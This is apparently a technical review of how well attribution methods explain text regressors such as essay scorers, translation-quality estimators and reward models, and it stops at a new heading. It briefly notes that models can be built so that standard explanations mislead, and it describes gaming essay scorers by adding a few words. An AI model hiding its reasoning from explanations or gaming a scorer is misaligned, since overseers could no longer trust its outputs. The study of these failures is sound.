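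With a text regressor, one could also check the size of a token's attribution score. Suppose a developer trains an essay scorer on data in which an invented token adds exactly 1 point to the grade. Running the model on new essays with and without the token shows whether it has learned this. If it has, and the effect doesn't depend on the rest of the essay, a complete attribution method should give the token about +1.0. A score of +0.3 would be an error even if the token ranked first.

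### Adding a cue that the model should ignore

One can also do the reverse and add something the model never learned to use. Tan and colleagues introduced such a test for what they call explanatory inversion, where an explanation justifies the output after the fact instead of showing how the input led to it.

Their regression experiment used synthetic tables with two features that determined the target and four distractors. After training, they replaced one distractor in the test data with values that closely followed the target. The model could not have learned this connection, so a faithful explanation should still give the distractor little weight.

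They combine two quantities into an inversion score:

IS = √((R² + (1 − F)²) / 2)

R is the correlation between changes in a feature's attribution score and changes in the model's output when that feature is perturbed. F weights the effect of removing each feature by its attribution score, and is meant to measure faithfulness. The inversion score is ideally 0%, but for SHAP on a small neural network it rose from 25.7% to 42.3% when the distractor was altered.

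Most of this increase has little to do with reliance on the output. R rose from 8.7% to 12.6%, and F fell from 64.8% to 41.5%. If only F had changed, the inversion score would still have reached 41.8%. The result is therefore mainly that of another removal test, with the usual weaknesses.

The definition of R is also questionable, because R can take its worst possible value when an explanation is exactly right. With the crude essay scorer that gives 0.01 points per word, ten more words raise both the grade and the score for length by 0.1, so R is 1. Any complete method has a similar problem, because its scores must change when the prediction does.

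The formula for F has trouble with negative scores. It adds up each attribution score times the absolute effect of removing the feature, then divides by the total size of the scores. For "not good", the Shapley values give

F = (0.25 × 1.0 − 1.25 × 2.5) / (0.25 + 1.25) = −1.92

which is far outside the intended range of 0 to 1. The published formula would need some adjustment before anyone applied it to grades.

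It is also unclear whether the network ignored the altered distractor. Training on irrelevant features usually leaves small weights rather than exact zeros, and if the new values affected the prediction, an explanation should give them some credit. Bastings and colleagues verified that their models used the planted cue. A corresponding check here would confirm that the prediction stays the same when the distractor changes.

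Tan and colleagues also ran a text experiment, but with a classifier. They trained a small BERT model to detect sentences containing "apple" or "banana" and inserted an uninformative word such as "peach" into 95% of the positive test sentences. The inversion score rose from 60.9% to 70.8% for SHAP and from 62.3% to 68.0% for integrated gradients, but only from 58.0% to 58.5% for LIME. In this experiment R did rise sharply for SHAP, from 7.4% to 46.0%.

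One remedy is to perturb the input slightly several times and shrink the scores of features whose attributions fluctuate. This lowered SHAP's inversion score on the altered regression data from 42.3% to 32.6%. However, the method breaks completeness because it divides different scores by different amounts.

### Synthetic ground truth for flight delays

Islam and colleagues tried to build an answer key for regression directly, using tables of flight delays rather than texts. They grouped 7.6 million European flights into six clusters, picked 300 flights from each cluster and made 100 slightly altered copies of each flight. This gave them 180,000 synthetic flights that they could share without revealing the originals. They then trained XGBoost, a model made of many decision trees, to predict the delays.

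Their reference explanation came from a second model, which predicts a delay by averaging the delays of the three most similar flights. To measure similarity, it weights each feature by XGBoost's overall importance for that feature. To explain a prediction, it multiplies each feature's value by its weight and rescales the products so that they sum to the predicted delay. If two features have products of 3 and 2 and the predicted delay is 10 minutes, the explanation attributes 6 minutes to the first and 4 to the second.

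SHAP's rankings matched this reference slightly better than LIME's, with average scores of 0.852 and 0.844 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The difference is about a fifth of the standard deviation between flights. SHAP did better by a larger margin when Islam and colleagues changed feature values and measured the effect on XGBoost's predictions. Changing SHAP's top five features moved the prediction by 27.0% on average and its bottom five by 16.0%, compared with 20.8% and 18.2% for LIME.

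The reference is not really ground truth, though. It uses the same weights for every flight, so it can't represent a feature that matters only for some flights. The second model makes nearly the same predictions as XGBoost, but it may use the features differently. The reference also divides up the whole delay, while SHAP explains the difference from the average prediction, so some of the mismatch is not evidence about faithfulness.

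### When methods disagree

Without a known correct explanation to check against, a practitioner may run several methods and hope that they agree, but they often don't. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed reported disagreements between explanations in their everyday work.

Bastings and colleagues show an example from a BERT sentiment classifier. For the token "eastwood" in a film review, the gradient norm gave the highest score in the sentence, gradient times input and LIME gave the lowest, and integrated gradients gave one in between. A developer checking whether the model relied on names to classify film reviews could find support for either conclusion, depending on the method.

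Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. In "not good", occlusion gives "good" a score of −1.0 and the Shapley value is +0.25, and both are correct because they measure different quantities. Agreement between methods doesn't prove that they are faithful, either. Gradient times input gives "good" and "not" the same scores as occlusion, but under both methods the two scores don't add up to the difference between the model's rating of "not good" and its rating of an empty text.

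Developers can even produce agreement between explanation methods on purpose. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes controlling the amount of disagreement during training. This might yield a simpler model that different methods all describe well, since most of them coincide on a purely linear model. It could also yield a model on which the methods share the same error. In either case the explanations describe a new model, so this doesn't help someone who wants to understand an essay scorer already in use.

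### Explanation quality for men and women

An average over many texts can hide explanations that are worse for some people than for others. Dhaini and colleagues tested six explanation methods on five language models, including BERT and GPT-2. They compared explanations for sentences about men with those for sentences about women, using seven measures of faithfulness, complexity and robustness to small changes in the input. All the tasks were classification. In two datasets the models had to identify gender, in another they had to recognize stereotypes, and in another they had to predict whether a defendant would reoffend.

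They ran 5,040 combinations of dataset, model, method, measure and random seed. The difference between men and women was statistically significant in 72.4% of these, compared with about 5% expected by chance. In 54.8% it was also at least a fifth of a standard deviation. The rate under this stricter criterion ranged from 49% for integrated gradients to 60% for a variant that multiplies integrated gradients by the input once more. The combinations overlap heavily, so they are equivalent to far fewer than 5,040 independent tests, but the pattern is too strong to be due to chance.

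The cause of the disparity is less clear. Dhaini and colleagues trained BERT and GPT-2 from scratch on balanced pairs of sentences that differed only in gendered words, but more than 80% of the runs still showed significant differences. They conclude that the explanation methods themselves contribute to the disparity.

A model can treat sentences about men and women differently even if the data are balanced. Suppose a classifier answers "male" unless it finds the word "she". Deleting "she" from "She is late" reverses the answer, but deleting "he" from "He is late" changes nothing. An explanation that gives all the credit to "she" in the first sentence and none to "he" in the second is correct, yet its comprehensiveness is high for the first sentence and zero for the second. Dhaini and colleagues' own results also suggest that the model has a large influence on such gaps, because different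 explanation methods often favored the same gender when applied to the same model.

For essay scorers, the same kind of audit could compare students with different first languages. The essays would need to have similar grades, because deleting words can change a high grade by more points than a low one.

### Failures of the method and failures of the test

An explanation method has clearly failed if it misses a planted cue that the model demonstrably uses, or if a new random seed changes its ranking of the important words, as happened with KernelSHAP. When deleting "not" from "not good" raises the rating, the fault lies with the test, which was designed for probabilities. The same goes for negative values of F and for disparities that come from how a model uses gendered words. Guided backpropagation is harder to judge because it failed on ordinary pictures but passed on pictures with two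 objects.

All of this assumes that nobody is trying to deceive the user, but earlier work cited by Tan and colleagues has shown that people can build models for which standard methods give misleading explanations.

The evidence for text regressors is thin, because the main experiments rarely combined text with a numerical output:

| Study | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Adebayo and colleagues | images | classes |
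| Atanasova and colleagues | text | classes |
| Bastings and colleagues | text | classes |
| Dhaini and colleagues | text | classes |
| Sithakoul and colleagues | tables | classes and numbers |
| Islam and colleagues | tables | numbers |
| Tan and colleagues | tables | numbers |
| Tan and colleagues | images and text | classes |

The problem with unnatural texts very likely carries over to text regressors, but the rankings of methods are less likely to. Those rankings depend on the measure even within a single dataset, and most of the tests on text did not check whether a score had the right size in points.

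## Comparing explanations with translation errors marked by people

In quality estimation, a regressor gives a translated sentence a single score, and people separately mark which of its words are wrong. If the regressor lowers its score because of those errors, a good explanation of the score should highlight them. Annotators already mark errors for practical reasons unrelated to explanation research, so explanations can be checked against existing annotations.

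This comparison directly measures only the explanations' plausibility. It may also provide evidence about their faithfulness, depending on the regressor, the explanation method and the marks.

### How people mark errors

Post-editing is the cheapest way to get these marks. A translator corrects the machine's output, software aligns the two versions, and every word the translator changed counts as an error. The number of edits divided by the length of the corrected sentence gives a sentence-level score called HTER. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2024) warn in *From Handcrafted Features to LLMs* that editors' personal styles can influence this score.

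Editors also change words that aren't wrong. *The Eval4NLP Shared Task on Explainable Quality Estimation* (Fomicheva, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a Romanian sentence machine-translated as "Serbian troops started pursuing Austria on 20 August in withdrawal". The editor moved the date to the front and wrote about retreating Austrians. The alignment software can't recognize moved words, so it labeled every word in the translation as an error. When three annotators highlighted only the words that justified a lower rating, the majority chose "Austria", "in" and "withdrawal".

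A more expensive scheme, MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), has professional translators mark each error and record its type and severity.

### Explaining a quality score from the hidden layers

In their 2021 study of rationale extraction, Fomicheva and colleagues used post-editing labels. Their regressors used the base-size XLM-R and scored translations into English from Romanian, Estonian and Nepali. The predictions correlated with the human ratings at 0.84 for Romanian and 0.66 for the other two. The main test covered sentences rated below 70 out of 100, which according to the rating guidelines should all contain errors. That left 438 Romanian, 640 Estonian and 935 Nepali sentences out of 1,000 each.

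They expected attribution to the input embeddings to fail. In one Estonian example, the system translated the name Pille as "Pilate". The embedding of "Pilate" is the same in this mistranslation as in a correct translation about Pontius Pilate. The error depends on the source and translation together, much as the lost star in "not good" depends on both words. A method that splits the penalty between "Pille" and "Pilate" therefore gives only part of it to "Pilate", the word that the test counts.

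They therefore applied the methods to the hidden layers, treating the token vectors at a given layer as the input. By that layer, the encoder may already have compared the two sentences, and the vector at "Pilate" can contain the result. Attributions from layers 9 to 11 matched the labels best. For simplicity, the researchers used a zero vector at each position as the reference input for integrated gradients.

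A score at layer 10 belongs to a position in the text, and the vector there already contains information from other words. The score may be a good guide to where the model stores evidence of an error, but it isn't strictly the contribution of the word at that position. Choosing the layer required some word labels, although training the regressor did not.

The main measure is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For one sentence, it equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong word has a higher attribution score than a randomly chosen correct word, with ties counting half. If the wrong words score 0.9 and 0.4 and the correct ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because only the order counts, a method that attributes 2 lost points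 to "Pilate" and one that attributes 20 could have the same AUC.

These are the averages over the test sentences:

| Source of the word scores | Romanian | Estonian | Nepali |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Information bottleneck | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Attention | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| The translation system's own word probabilities | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
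| A model trained on word labels | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

The information bottleneck method adds as much noise as possible to each token's vector without spoiling the prediction, and treats tokens that tolerate little noise as important. The attention method uses the weights with which the encoder mixes tokens, averaged over the layer's attention heads (parallel units that each compute their own weights). Attention did best for two of the three languages, but its weights are never negative and have no unit, so they can't show whether a word raised or lowered the score, or how many points an error took off.

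The table's random row looks wrong. For Estonian, its top-ranked word is an error in 65% of sentences, although only 36% of the words are errors. Its values closely resemble those for LIME in the paper's appendix, where random scores get exactly 0.50. The paper also mentions LIME when discussing this table, but the table has no LIME row. The random row may well be LIME's, mislabeled as random, in which case integrated gradients beat chance by more than the table shows.

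On all sentences with at least one error, LIME scored 0.51 for Romanian, 0.55 for Estonian and 0.52 for Nepali, while integrated gradients scored 0.73, 0.64 and 0.66. LIME may have scored lower partly because it deletes words, which creates omissions.

Fomicheva and colleagues also planted random insertions, deletions, replacements and swaps in human translations from Spanish and trained a classifier to detect the damaged sentences. It reached an F1 score of 0.97, so it must have picked up most of the errors. The damaged words received more attribution in the later layers. The source words received very little, but they did matter in the real Estonian data, as they should, since one can't judge a translation without the source.

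They also found that the words with the highest attribution tended to be rare when the predicted quality was low and common when it was high. A regressor that detects errors would show this pattern, because rare words are harder to translate. But a regressor that simply penalizes rare words would show it too, and its explanations would still match the marked errors better than chance.

### The Eval4NLP shared task

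Later in 2021, the Eval4NLP workshop held a competition based on this idea. Each team had to predict a quality score for every translation and assign scores to its words. Annotators rated each translation on a slider and highlighted the words that explained their rating. In the same translations from Romanian, they highlighted 13% of the words, compared with 22% in the post-editing labels. Agreement between annotators on the translated words, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect), ranged from 0.45 for Estonian to 0.67 for Romanian.

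Six teams took part. Two of the language pairs, Russian–German and German–Chinese, had no training data for the quality scores. These are the AUCs for some of the entries and baselines:

| How the system scored words | Romanian–English | Estonian–English | Russian–German | German–Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME (baseline) | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| SHAP on a different scorer (baseline) | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
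| Gradients at the embeddings | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Attention | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Training on artificial word labels | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Training on human word labels | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.71 |

The organizers think the gradient entry did poorly because it computed gradients at the embedding layer. The Romanian results partly support this. The gradient and attention entries predicted the human ratings equally well on Romanian (a correlation of 0.90 for both), so the gap of 0.20 in AUC can't come from a less accurate regressor. But the two teams used different models, and the attention entry also scaled its weights by the size of the vectors they multiply.

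The regressor probably matters for German–Chinese. The attention entry's predictions correlated with the ratings at only 0.33, and its AUC dropped to 0.68. If a regressor mostly misses what people dislike about a translation, a faithful explanation of its score should differ from the errors they mark.

The overall winner made its own word labels by comparing machine translations with human ones, then trained on those labels. This is a good way to find errors, but the model learns to mark errors as a second task alongside scoring, so its marks can be accurate without explaining the score.

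### Combining attention with gradients

An attention weight reflects how much of a token's information the model draws on, but not whether that information affects the score. For the 2022 competition at WMT, an annual machine translation conference, Rei, Treviso and colleagues (2022), in *COMETKIWI*, multiplied the two:

word score = attention weight × ‖gradient of the quality score with respect to the value vector‖

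If the predicted score doesn't change with the value vector (the information drawn from the token), the gradient is zero and so is the word's score. This was the paper's best method, and it won the explanation track for all but two language pairs.

Most of the improvement, though, came from averaging the five best attention heads. With one of the encoders, on language pairs with post-editing labels, the previous year's attention method averaged 0.562 over AUC and two similar measures. Adding gradients raised this to 0.563, and averaging the heads raised it to 0.588. On the MQM data, the corresponding scores were 0.510, 0.524 and 0.563.

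Rei and colleagues chose those five heads from the encoder's 384 (24 layers of 16) because their explanations best matched the errors marked in a development set. The result holds up on new sentences, which shows that some heads track errors. It doesn't show that the score depends mainly on those heads, because this selection would have left out any head that strongly affected the score but didn't match the human marks.

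In a follow-up, *The Inside Story*, Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues (2023) applied similar methods to metrics that also compare the translation with a human reference translation, so they aren't quality estimation in the strict sense. They found that the best method depended on the model's design. For UniTE, which encodes all the sentences together, attention times gradient did best, with an average AUC of 0.693. For COMET, which encodes them separately, the best method measured how closely each translated word's vector resembles some word's vector in the reference. It scored 0.679, compared with 0.669 for attention times gradient.

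The vector comparison uses no information about the model's score. If COMET's encoder had a different output layer, such as one with reversed weights, the word scores would stay the same. A method can therefore agree closely with human marks even if it can't faithfully explain how the model computed its output.

The same study planted serious errors in 2,610 correct translations from Chinese. The explanations found invented content most easily. COMET's explanations did poorly on wrong numbers, wrong names and negation errors. Earlier research had reported similar weaknesses in the metric itself, which may be the cause. But two different numbers may also have similar vectors, in which case the vector comparison would miss the error even if the score fell. Comparing COMET's scores for the correct and damaged translations would show whether the metric also missed the error or only the explanation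 did.

### Metrics that predict the errors directly

Researchers now more often train or prompt a model to mark the errors. WMT made error detection the first task of its 2026 evaluation competition. The usual measure is F1, which combines precision P (the share of marked text that is really wrong) and recall R (the share of wrong text that the system marked):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

In *Beyond Prompts* (2026), GEMBA-MQM, which prompts a language model to list translation errors, had a precision of 42.1% and a recall of 19.9%, for an F1 of 27.0%. MQM-AE did better, with an F1 of 31.4%. *Rubric-as-Experts* (2026) notes that such systems miss valid errors when given a narrow list of error types and often raise false alarms when given a very broad one. Its method therefore selects a list for each translation.

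Systems did poorly in the 2025 competition. The best one averaged a character-level F1 of 13.5% over 16 language pairs (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*). A second human annotator, scored against the first, averaged 47.5% over the 14 pairs that had one.

Scores vary widely around that average, depending on the language pair. For English–Maasai, the second annotator scored 93%, because the annotators often marked the entire text as wrong. For English–Japanese, the second annotator scored only 12.0%, so the best system could hardly be expected to score much higher than the 10.1% it did.

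*Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) compares methods for marking translation errors with the edits of six professionals who each post-edited the same texts. The edits of one professional matched those of another with an average F1 of 0.41. XCOMET, a model trained to mark errors, scored 0.37 when it returned probabilities instead of yes-or-no marks, and the best signal from inside the translation system scored 0.34. When the labels came from only one editor, the uncertainty ranges of the better methods largely overlapped, so the choice of editor could change the ranking.

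These F1 figures cannot be compared with the AUCs of the earlier studies. The two experiments from 2021 tested attribution and direct training on the same sentences, and direct training matched the human marks better for every language pair. Direct training is probably the better choice for someone who only wants to find the errors, as long as labels or good artificial ones are available.

Marking the errors in a translation doesn't explain why a regressor gave its score. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) presents one model that predicts quality scores and a separate one that writes out errors. The second model's marks describe the translation, but the first model may have lowered its score for some other reason. XCOMET produces a score and error marks from one network, but its score doesn't necessarily follow from its marks either.

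The exception is a system that calculates its score from the marks. MQM generally subtracts 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one, so a translation with one major and two minor errors gets −7. If a model predicts the errors and the system calculates the score from them this way, the marks account for the whole score. They still don't explain why the model marked a particular word as an error.

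### What a match can show

Suppose a regressor lowers its score for half of the marked errors and ignores the other half. A perfectly faithful method would rank the first half above all the correct words and leave the second half tied with them. The AUC would then be

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

which is what integrated gradients got for Romanian. A mediocre method applied to a perfect regressor could produce the same number. So could a perfect method and a perfect regressor if half of the marked words were words that the editor had merely moved. The AUC alone can't distinguish between these cases.

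A high match is most informative when the method could not find the errors by itself. Integrated gradients computes its scores from the regressor's output and uses no other information about translation, so its match of 0.75 is reasonable evidence that the regressor responds to errors or to something that accompanies them, such as rare words. The evidence is weaker when researchers selected attention heads for their agreement with the marks, and the vector comparison provides hardly any.

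Researchers can test the three possible causes of a low match separately. A second set of annotations shows how much agreement with the labels is possible. Applying several methods to one regressor, as Fomicheva and colleagues did, keeps the model and the labels fixed, so differences in AUC must come from the methods. Even then, the method with the highest AUC is best only at finding errors, and another method may describe the regressor more accurately.

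The direct way to find out whether the regressor uses an error is to correct it and run the regressor again, as with the misspelled "recieve". Post-editing datasets already contain the corrected sentences. If a corrected sentence were the reference input, a complete method's word scores would have to add up to the difference between the regressor's outputs for the original and corrected sentences. This comparison would test the size of the word scores as well as their order.

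## Audits of essay scorers and reward models

An audit uses explanations to look for faults in a particular model. Essay scorers are harder to audit than translation scorers because essay grades normally come without marked words to compare the explanation with. Auditors instead look for odd attribution scores, such as high scores for words that shouldn't matter, and then alter essays to test whether the grade really depends on those words.

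### Three essay scorers

Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, audited three models trained on ASAP, a public collection of high-school students' essays on eight questions. The first, SkipFlow, is a network designed to capture an essay's coherence. The second, a memory network, compares each essay with stored examples of every grade. The third adds a linear output layer to BERT and is trained to minimize squared error. The models' agreement with human graders was similar, between 0.74 and 0.78 on quadratic weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by the square of its size.

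The researchers used integrated gradients with an all-zero input as the reference, because an empty essay should get a grade of 0. They write that the word scores therefore sum to the grade, but this is true only if the network returns 0 for that input, which training on real essays doesn't ensure. On two of the eight questions, the lowest possible grade is 1 or 2, not 0.

One example essay was about censorship in libraries. SkipFlow's attribution scores were all in the first 30% of the text. The memory network's scores covered the whole essay but were higher for words such as "to" and "of" than for "shelves" or "libraries". For BERT, most of the attribution fell on the delimiter tokens that mark the start and end of the text.

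The BERT result may come partly from the reference input, because the all-zero reference replaced the delimiters along with the words. Singla and colleagues avoided this problem for the memory network by leaving its stored essays unchanged in the reference. If they had also left BERT's delimiters unchanged, the whole difference in score would have been attributed to the words.

### Deleting the lowest-ranked words

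Next they deleted words, starting with those with the lowest attribution scores. With a quarter of the words gone, the BERT scorer kept about 95% of its original agreement with the grades humans had given the intact essays. The other two scorers tolerated even more deletion. Two language-testing experts compared altered essays with the originals and agreed that the grades should fall, often because they could no longer understand the text.

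But agreement can remain high while almost every grade changes. If all the grades fall by a similar amount, good essays still score above bad ones, and kappa drops only a little. The appendix has figures for the question graded from 0 to 30, and an earlier version of the audit, Parekh, Singla and colleagues (2020), in *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat! Interpreting Automatic Essay Scoring Mechanism*, has figures for the same question. These are the results of deleting the lowest-ranked 20% of words:

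| Scorer | Year of paper | Essays whose grade fell | Average fall, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkipFlow | 2020 | 18% | 1% |
| SkipFlow | 2021 | 96% | 11% |
| Memory network | 2020 and 2021 | 32% | 1% |
| BERT | 2021 | 88% | 5% |

For BERT, a fall of 5% of the scale is 1.5 points out of 30, which a student would notice. The figures in the two SkipFlow rows differ too much to describe the same experiment. The later one also conflicts with the finding about the first 30% of the essay. If SkipFlow ignored the rest, many words could be deleted without changing the score.

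The researchers don't make it entirely clear which words they deleted. They call the words unimportant, which suggests scores near zero, but their formula ranks words by signed score, which would put the most negative words at the bottom. Deletion should have raised the grades if the words had negative scores, or left them unchanged if the scores were near zero. Either way, the attribution scores predicted the effect on BERT's grades badly.

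An essay's score might barely change whichever quarter of its words is deleted, in which case ranking the words by attribution would have made no difference. Singla and colleagues did not test this by deleting words at random themselves. For the memory network, they cite an earlier study by Kumar and colleagues in which deleting a similar number of words lowered scores by 20%, compared with less than 1% when the words were selected by attribution. Parekh and colleagues specify that the earlier deletions were random, but they give the amount deleted as 20% of the words, while the 2021 paper gives it as 40%.

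There is some evidence that integrated gradients found expendable words for the memory network, but it depends on comparing experiments from different papers, and there is no such comparison for BERT. A random-deletion test on the same essays would have been easy to run, and without one I'd say the headline figure is weak evidence about the explanations.

### What the attributions added

Several of the audit's main findings did not require attributions. Shuffling the sentences changed scores by 10% for SkipFlow, 2% for the memory network and 3% for BERT, and scores rose about as often as they fell. Shuffling the words had similar effects. Singla and colleagues conclude that the models treat an essay as a bag of words, and the scores alone support most of that conclusion.

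They add that shuffling sentences changed the attributions by less than 0.002%. This can't be right for a single essay if its grade moved by several percent, because the reference stayed the same and completeness requires the word scores to add up to the difference between the shuffled essay's grade and the reference's. The figure might be an average in which increases and decreases cancel out.

Adding as few as three words could also change the scorers' grades for many essays, in some tests by half the scale on average, although the human experts recommended only a small reduction. Many of these words were rare in the training essays and appeared mainly in essays with one particular grade, so the models had probably learned an accidental association between the words and the grade.

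Here the attributions did help detect manipulation. The added words received about three times as much attribution as ordinary words, and the researchers trained a small network to recognize manipulated essays from this pattern. Its accuracy averaged 94.3% with added words it had not seen in training. On one question it reached 90%, compared with 71% for a similar detector that used BERT's embeddings instead of attribution scores.

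Those tests contained equal numbers of manipulated and ordinary essays, which no real exam would have. With a precision of 84% and a recall of 99% on the same question, the detector must have flagged about 19% of the ordinary essays. If one essay in a hundred were manipulated, only about one in twenty flagged essays would be manipulated. The detector could still help a testing company decide which essays a person should read, but its flags would be a poor basis for accusing a student.

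### Reward models and their arbitrary zero

Reward models usually learn from comparisons, so adding one constant to all their rewards changes nothing. The constant can even differ from prompt to prompt, as the usual training loss shows. For a prompt x with a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, give it as

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

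If one adds a number c(x) to the reward of every response to x, the difference inside the loss becomes

[r(x, y⁺) + c(x)] − [r(x, y⁻) + c(x)] = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)

The comparisons therefore cannot determine c(x), so a response to one prompt can receive a higher reward than a response to another without being better.

The choice of reference input can determine whether two reward models that rank responses identically get the same explanation. Suppose two models are identical, except that one adds 3 points to every response whenever the prompt contains the word "recipe". They have the same training loss and rank the responses to every prompt in the same order. If the reference is an empty prompt and an empty response, the Shapley value of "recipe" is 3 points higher for the model that adds the points. If the reference keeps the prompt and changes only the response, the 3 points cancel and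 the two explanations are the same.

An explanation of a reward should therefore compare the response with another response to the same prompt. This could be an empty response, but developers probably include few of those in their training comparisons, so its reward may also be close to arbitrary. A rival response is better, though its words don't line up with those of the response being explained. An edited version of the response avoids both problems.

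Differences in reward are log-odds under the Bradley–Terry formula, so an edit that raises a response's reward by 0.5 multiplies its odds of being preferred to a given alternative by e^0.5, or about 1.65.

### Spreading a reward over tokens

Some researchers use attribution to train language models rather than to explain rewards. In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, the language model receives one reward at the end of its response, which gives little indication of which tokens contributed to it. In *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025) compute SHAP or LIME scores for the tokens, convert them into positive shares that sum to 1, and divide the reward accordingly. They then use an automatic search to set the weight given to each source of scores.

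They compared the trained models with the model they had started from. The table shows how often a GPT-4 Turbo judge preferred the trained model's answers, after a correction for length, for two sets of training data:

| How the reward reached the tokens | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| All at the end | 48.7% | 57.6% |
| By attention | 51.4% | 61.4% |
| By SHAP | 54.0% | 53.8% |
| By LIME | 54.4% | 59.2% |
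| By SHAP and LIME, with searched weights | 56.3% | 64.8% |
| By SHAP, LIME and attention, with searched weights | 51.0% | 59.6% |

SHAP improved results on one dataset and worsened them on the other. Adding attention to the best combination made it worse, even though the search could have given attention a weight of zero. Koo and colleagues attribute the decline to running too few trials for the larger search.

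Converting attribution scores into positive shares discards their signs, so the shares are not explanations in the sense used so far. Suppose a response has two tokens with attribution scores of +1.5 and −0.5, which the conversion (a softmax) turns into shares of 88% and 12%. With a reward of 2, the tokens receive 1.76 and 0.24. Subtracting 4 from every reward for this prompt leaves the reward model's training loss unchanged, but the tokens now receive −1.76 and −0.24, so the token that helped most gets the largest penalty. The reinforcement learning algorithm compares rewards with expected rewards and may offset part of this shift, but the token rewards alone can't show which words raised the reward model's score.

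Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, start from a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. Its developers train it to judge whether steps are correct, so positive and negative rewards have a clearer meaning. A token's influence is its occlusion score with a neutral token as the replacement, which they estimate from a single backward pass to save time:

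I_i ≈ ∇_i · (e_i − e₀)

Here ∇_i is the gradient for token i, e_i is its embedding and e₀ is the embedding of the neutral token. The formula is gradient times input, with e₀ as the reference instead of zero. Each token then receives its step's reward, plus a bonus if the step is right or a penalty if it is wrong, in proportion to the size of the token's influence.

A 7-billion-parameter math model trained only on whether its final answers were right averaged 48.0% on seven benchmarks. Adding the step rewards raised this to 50.6%, and spreading them over the tokens raised it to 53.8%. The gain from spreading depended heavily on the choice of neutral token. Padding gave 53.8%, the average embedding of the vocabulary 52.5%, and an all-zero embedding 51.4%. The token that ends a chat turn gave 50.3%, slightly worse than not spreading the rewards. Wu and colleagues suggest that this token isn't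 neutral because it signals a finished answer, which the reward model evaluates.

Using the signs of the influences lowered the average from 53.8% to 52.6%. Accurate signs might be expected to help, because they would separate the tokens that raised the reward from those that lowered it. The researchers think the positive and negative amounts may be out of balance within a step. The training results can't show whether this imbalance or inaccurate signs caused the drop. One could test the signs directly by replacing a sample of tokens, rerunning the reward model and comparing the real changes with the estimates.

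### Contribution and causal effect inside a reward model

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents software that makes such a comparison for parts of the network instead of words. In a typical reward model, the reward is r = w·h + b, where the final vector h is the sum of what each layer's attention and feed-forward blocks added. Taking the dot product of each addition with w divides the reward exactly among the blocks, apart from a complication with the final normalization. This attribution takes about ten seconds for a pair of responses.

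Patching instead tests how a block affects the reward. The software runs the model on one response, replaces one block's output with the output that block gave for the other response, and records how the reward changes. Doing this for all 64 blocks of an 8-billion-parameter model takes about half an hour.

Attribution and patching ranked the blocks very differently. For one pair of responses in the helpfulness category, attribution ranked the feed-forward blocks of the last three layers highest, with the last contributing 5.60. Patching the first layer's feed-forward block had the largest effect, 30.31. Over three pairs per model, the rank correlation between the two measures averaged −0.256 for one reward model and −0.027 for another. Three pairs are far too few for a reliable average, but they show that a block's attribution can be a bad guide to the effect of changing it.

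An early block can have a large effect despite a small direct contribution because every later layer uses its output. Nadaf attributes the small effects of the late blocks to redundancy, with parallel paths compensating when one block changes. That can't be the whole explanation for the last block, because only a normalization and the linear output come after it. The normalization or the way the software matches up responses of different lengths may also matter.

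These correlations do not apply directly to word-level attribution, but the underlying problem does, as the word "good" in the two-word review model showed.

### Explanations in words

Scores for single tokens cannot easily describe a preference such as "likes numbered steps". He and colleagues train a language model to describe such preferences by comparing a higher-scoring response with a lower-scoring one. A second language model then adds the described feature to the lower-scoring response, which should raise the reward, and removes it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower the reward. The first model learns from descriptions that pass both tests.

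For a prompt asking why cattle can fly, the proposed explanation was that the reward model gives higher rewards to responses that answer directly before giving background. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of the weaker response raised its reward from 0.30 to 3.03, but that response had muddled the facts, so the addition also made it more accurate. Removing the direct answer from the start of the stronger response lowered its reward from 7.06 to 5.75. This is a better test of the explanation because the edited response still says later that cattle can't fly.

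The researchers evaluated three descriptions for each of 300 new pairs. Across three reward models, the final explainers' descriptions passed both tests 38% to 48% of the time. GPT-4o's descriptions passed 35% to 38% of the time, and those from an earlier method with a fixed list of attributes passed 19% to 23% of the time. If every edit were equally likely to raise or lower the reward, 25% would pass by chance. The actual rate for irrelevant edits could be higher or lower, and measuring it would make these percentages easier to interpret.

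The descriptions did far better on a weaker test. When a language model was given a description and asked which response it fitted, it picked the higher-scoring one 82% to 92% of the time. Most descriptions named a real difference between the responses, but fewer than half named one that moved the reward in both directions. A reader who only compared the explanation with the two responses would have accepted many of the descriptions that failed the stronger test.

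### Choosing the intervention

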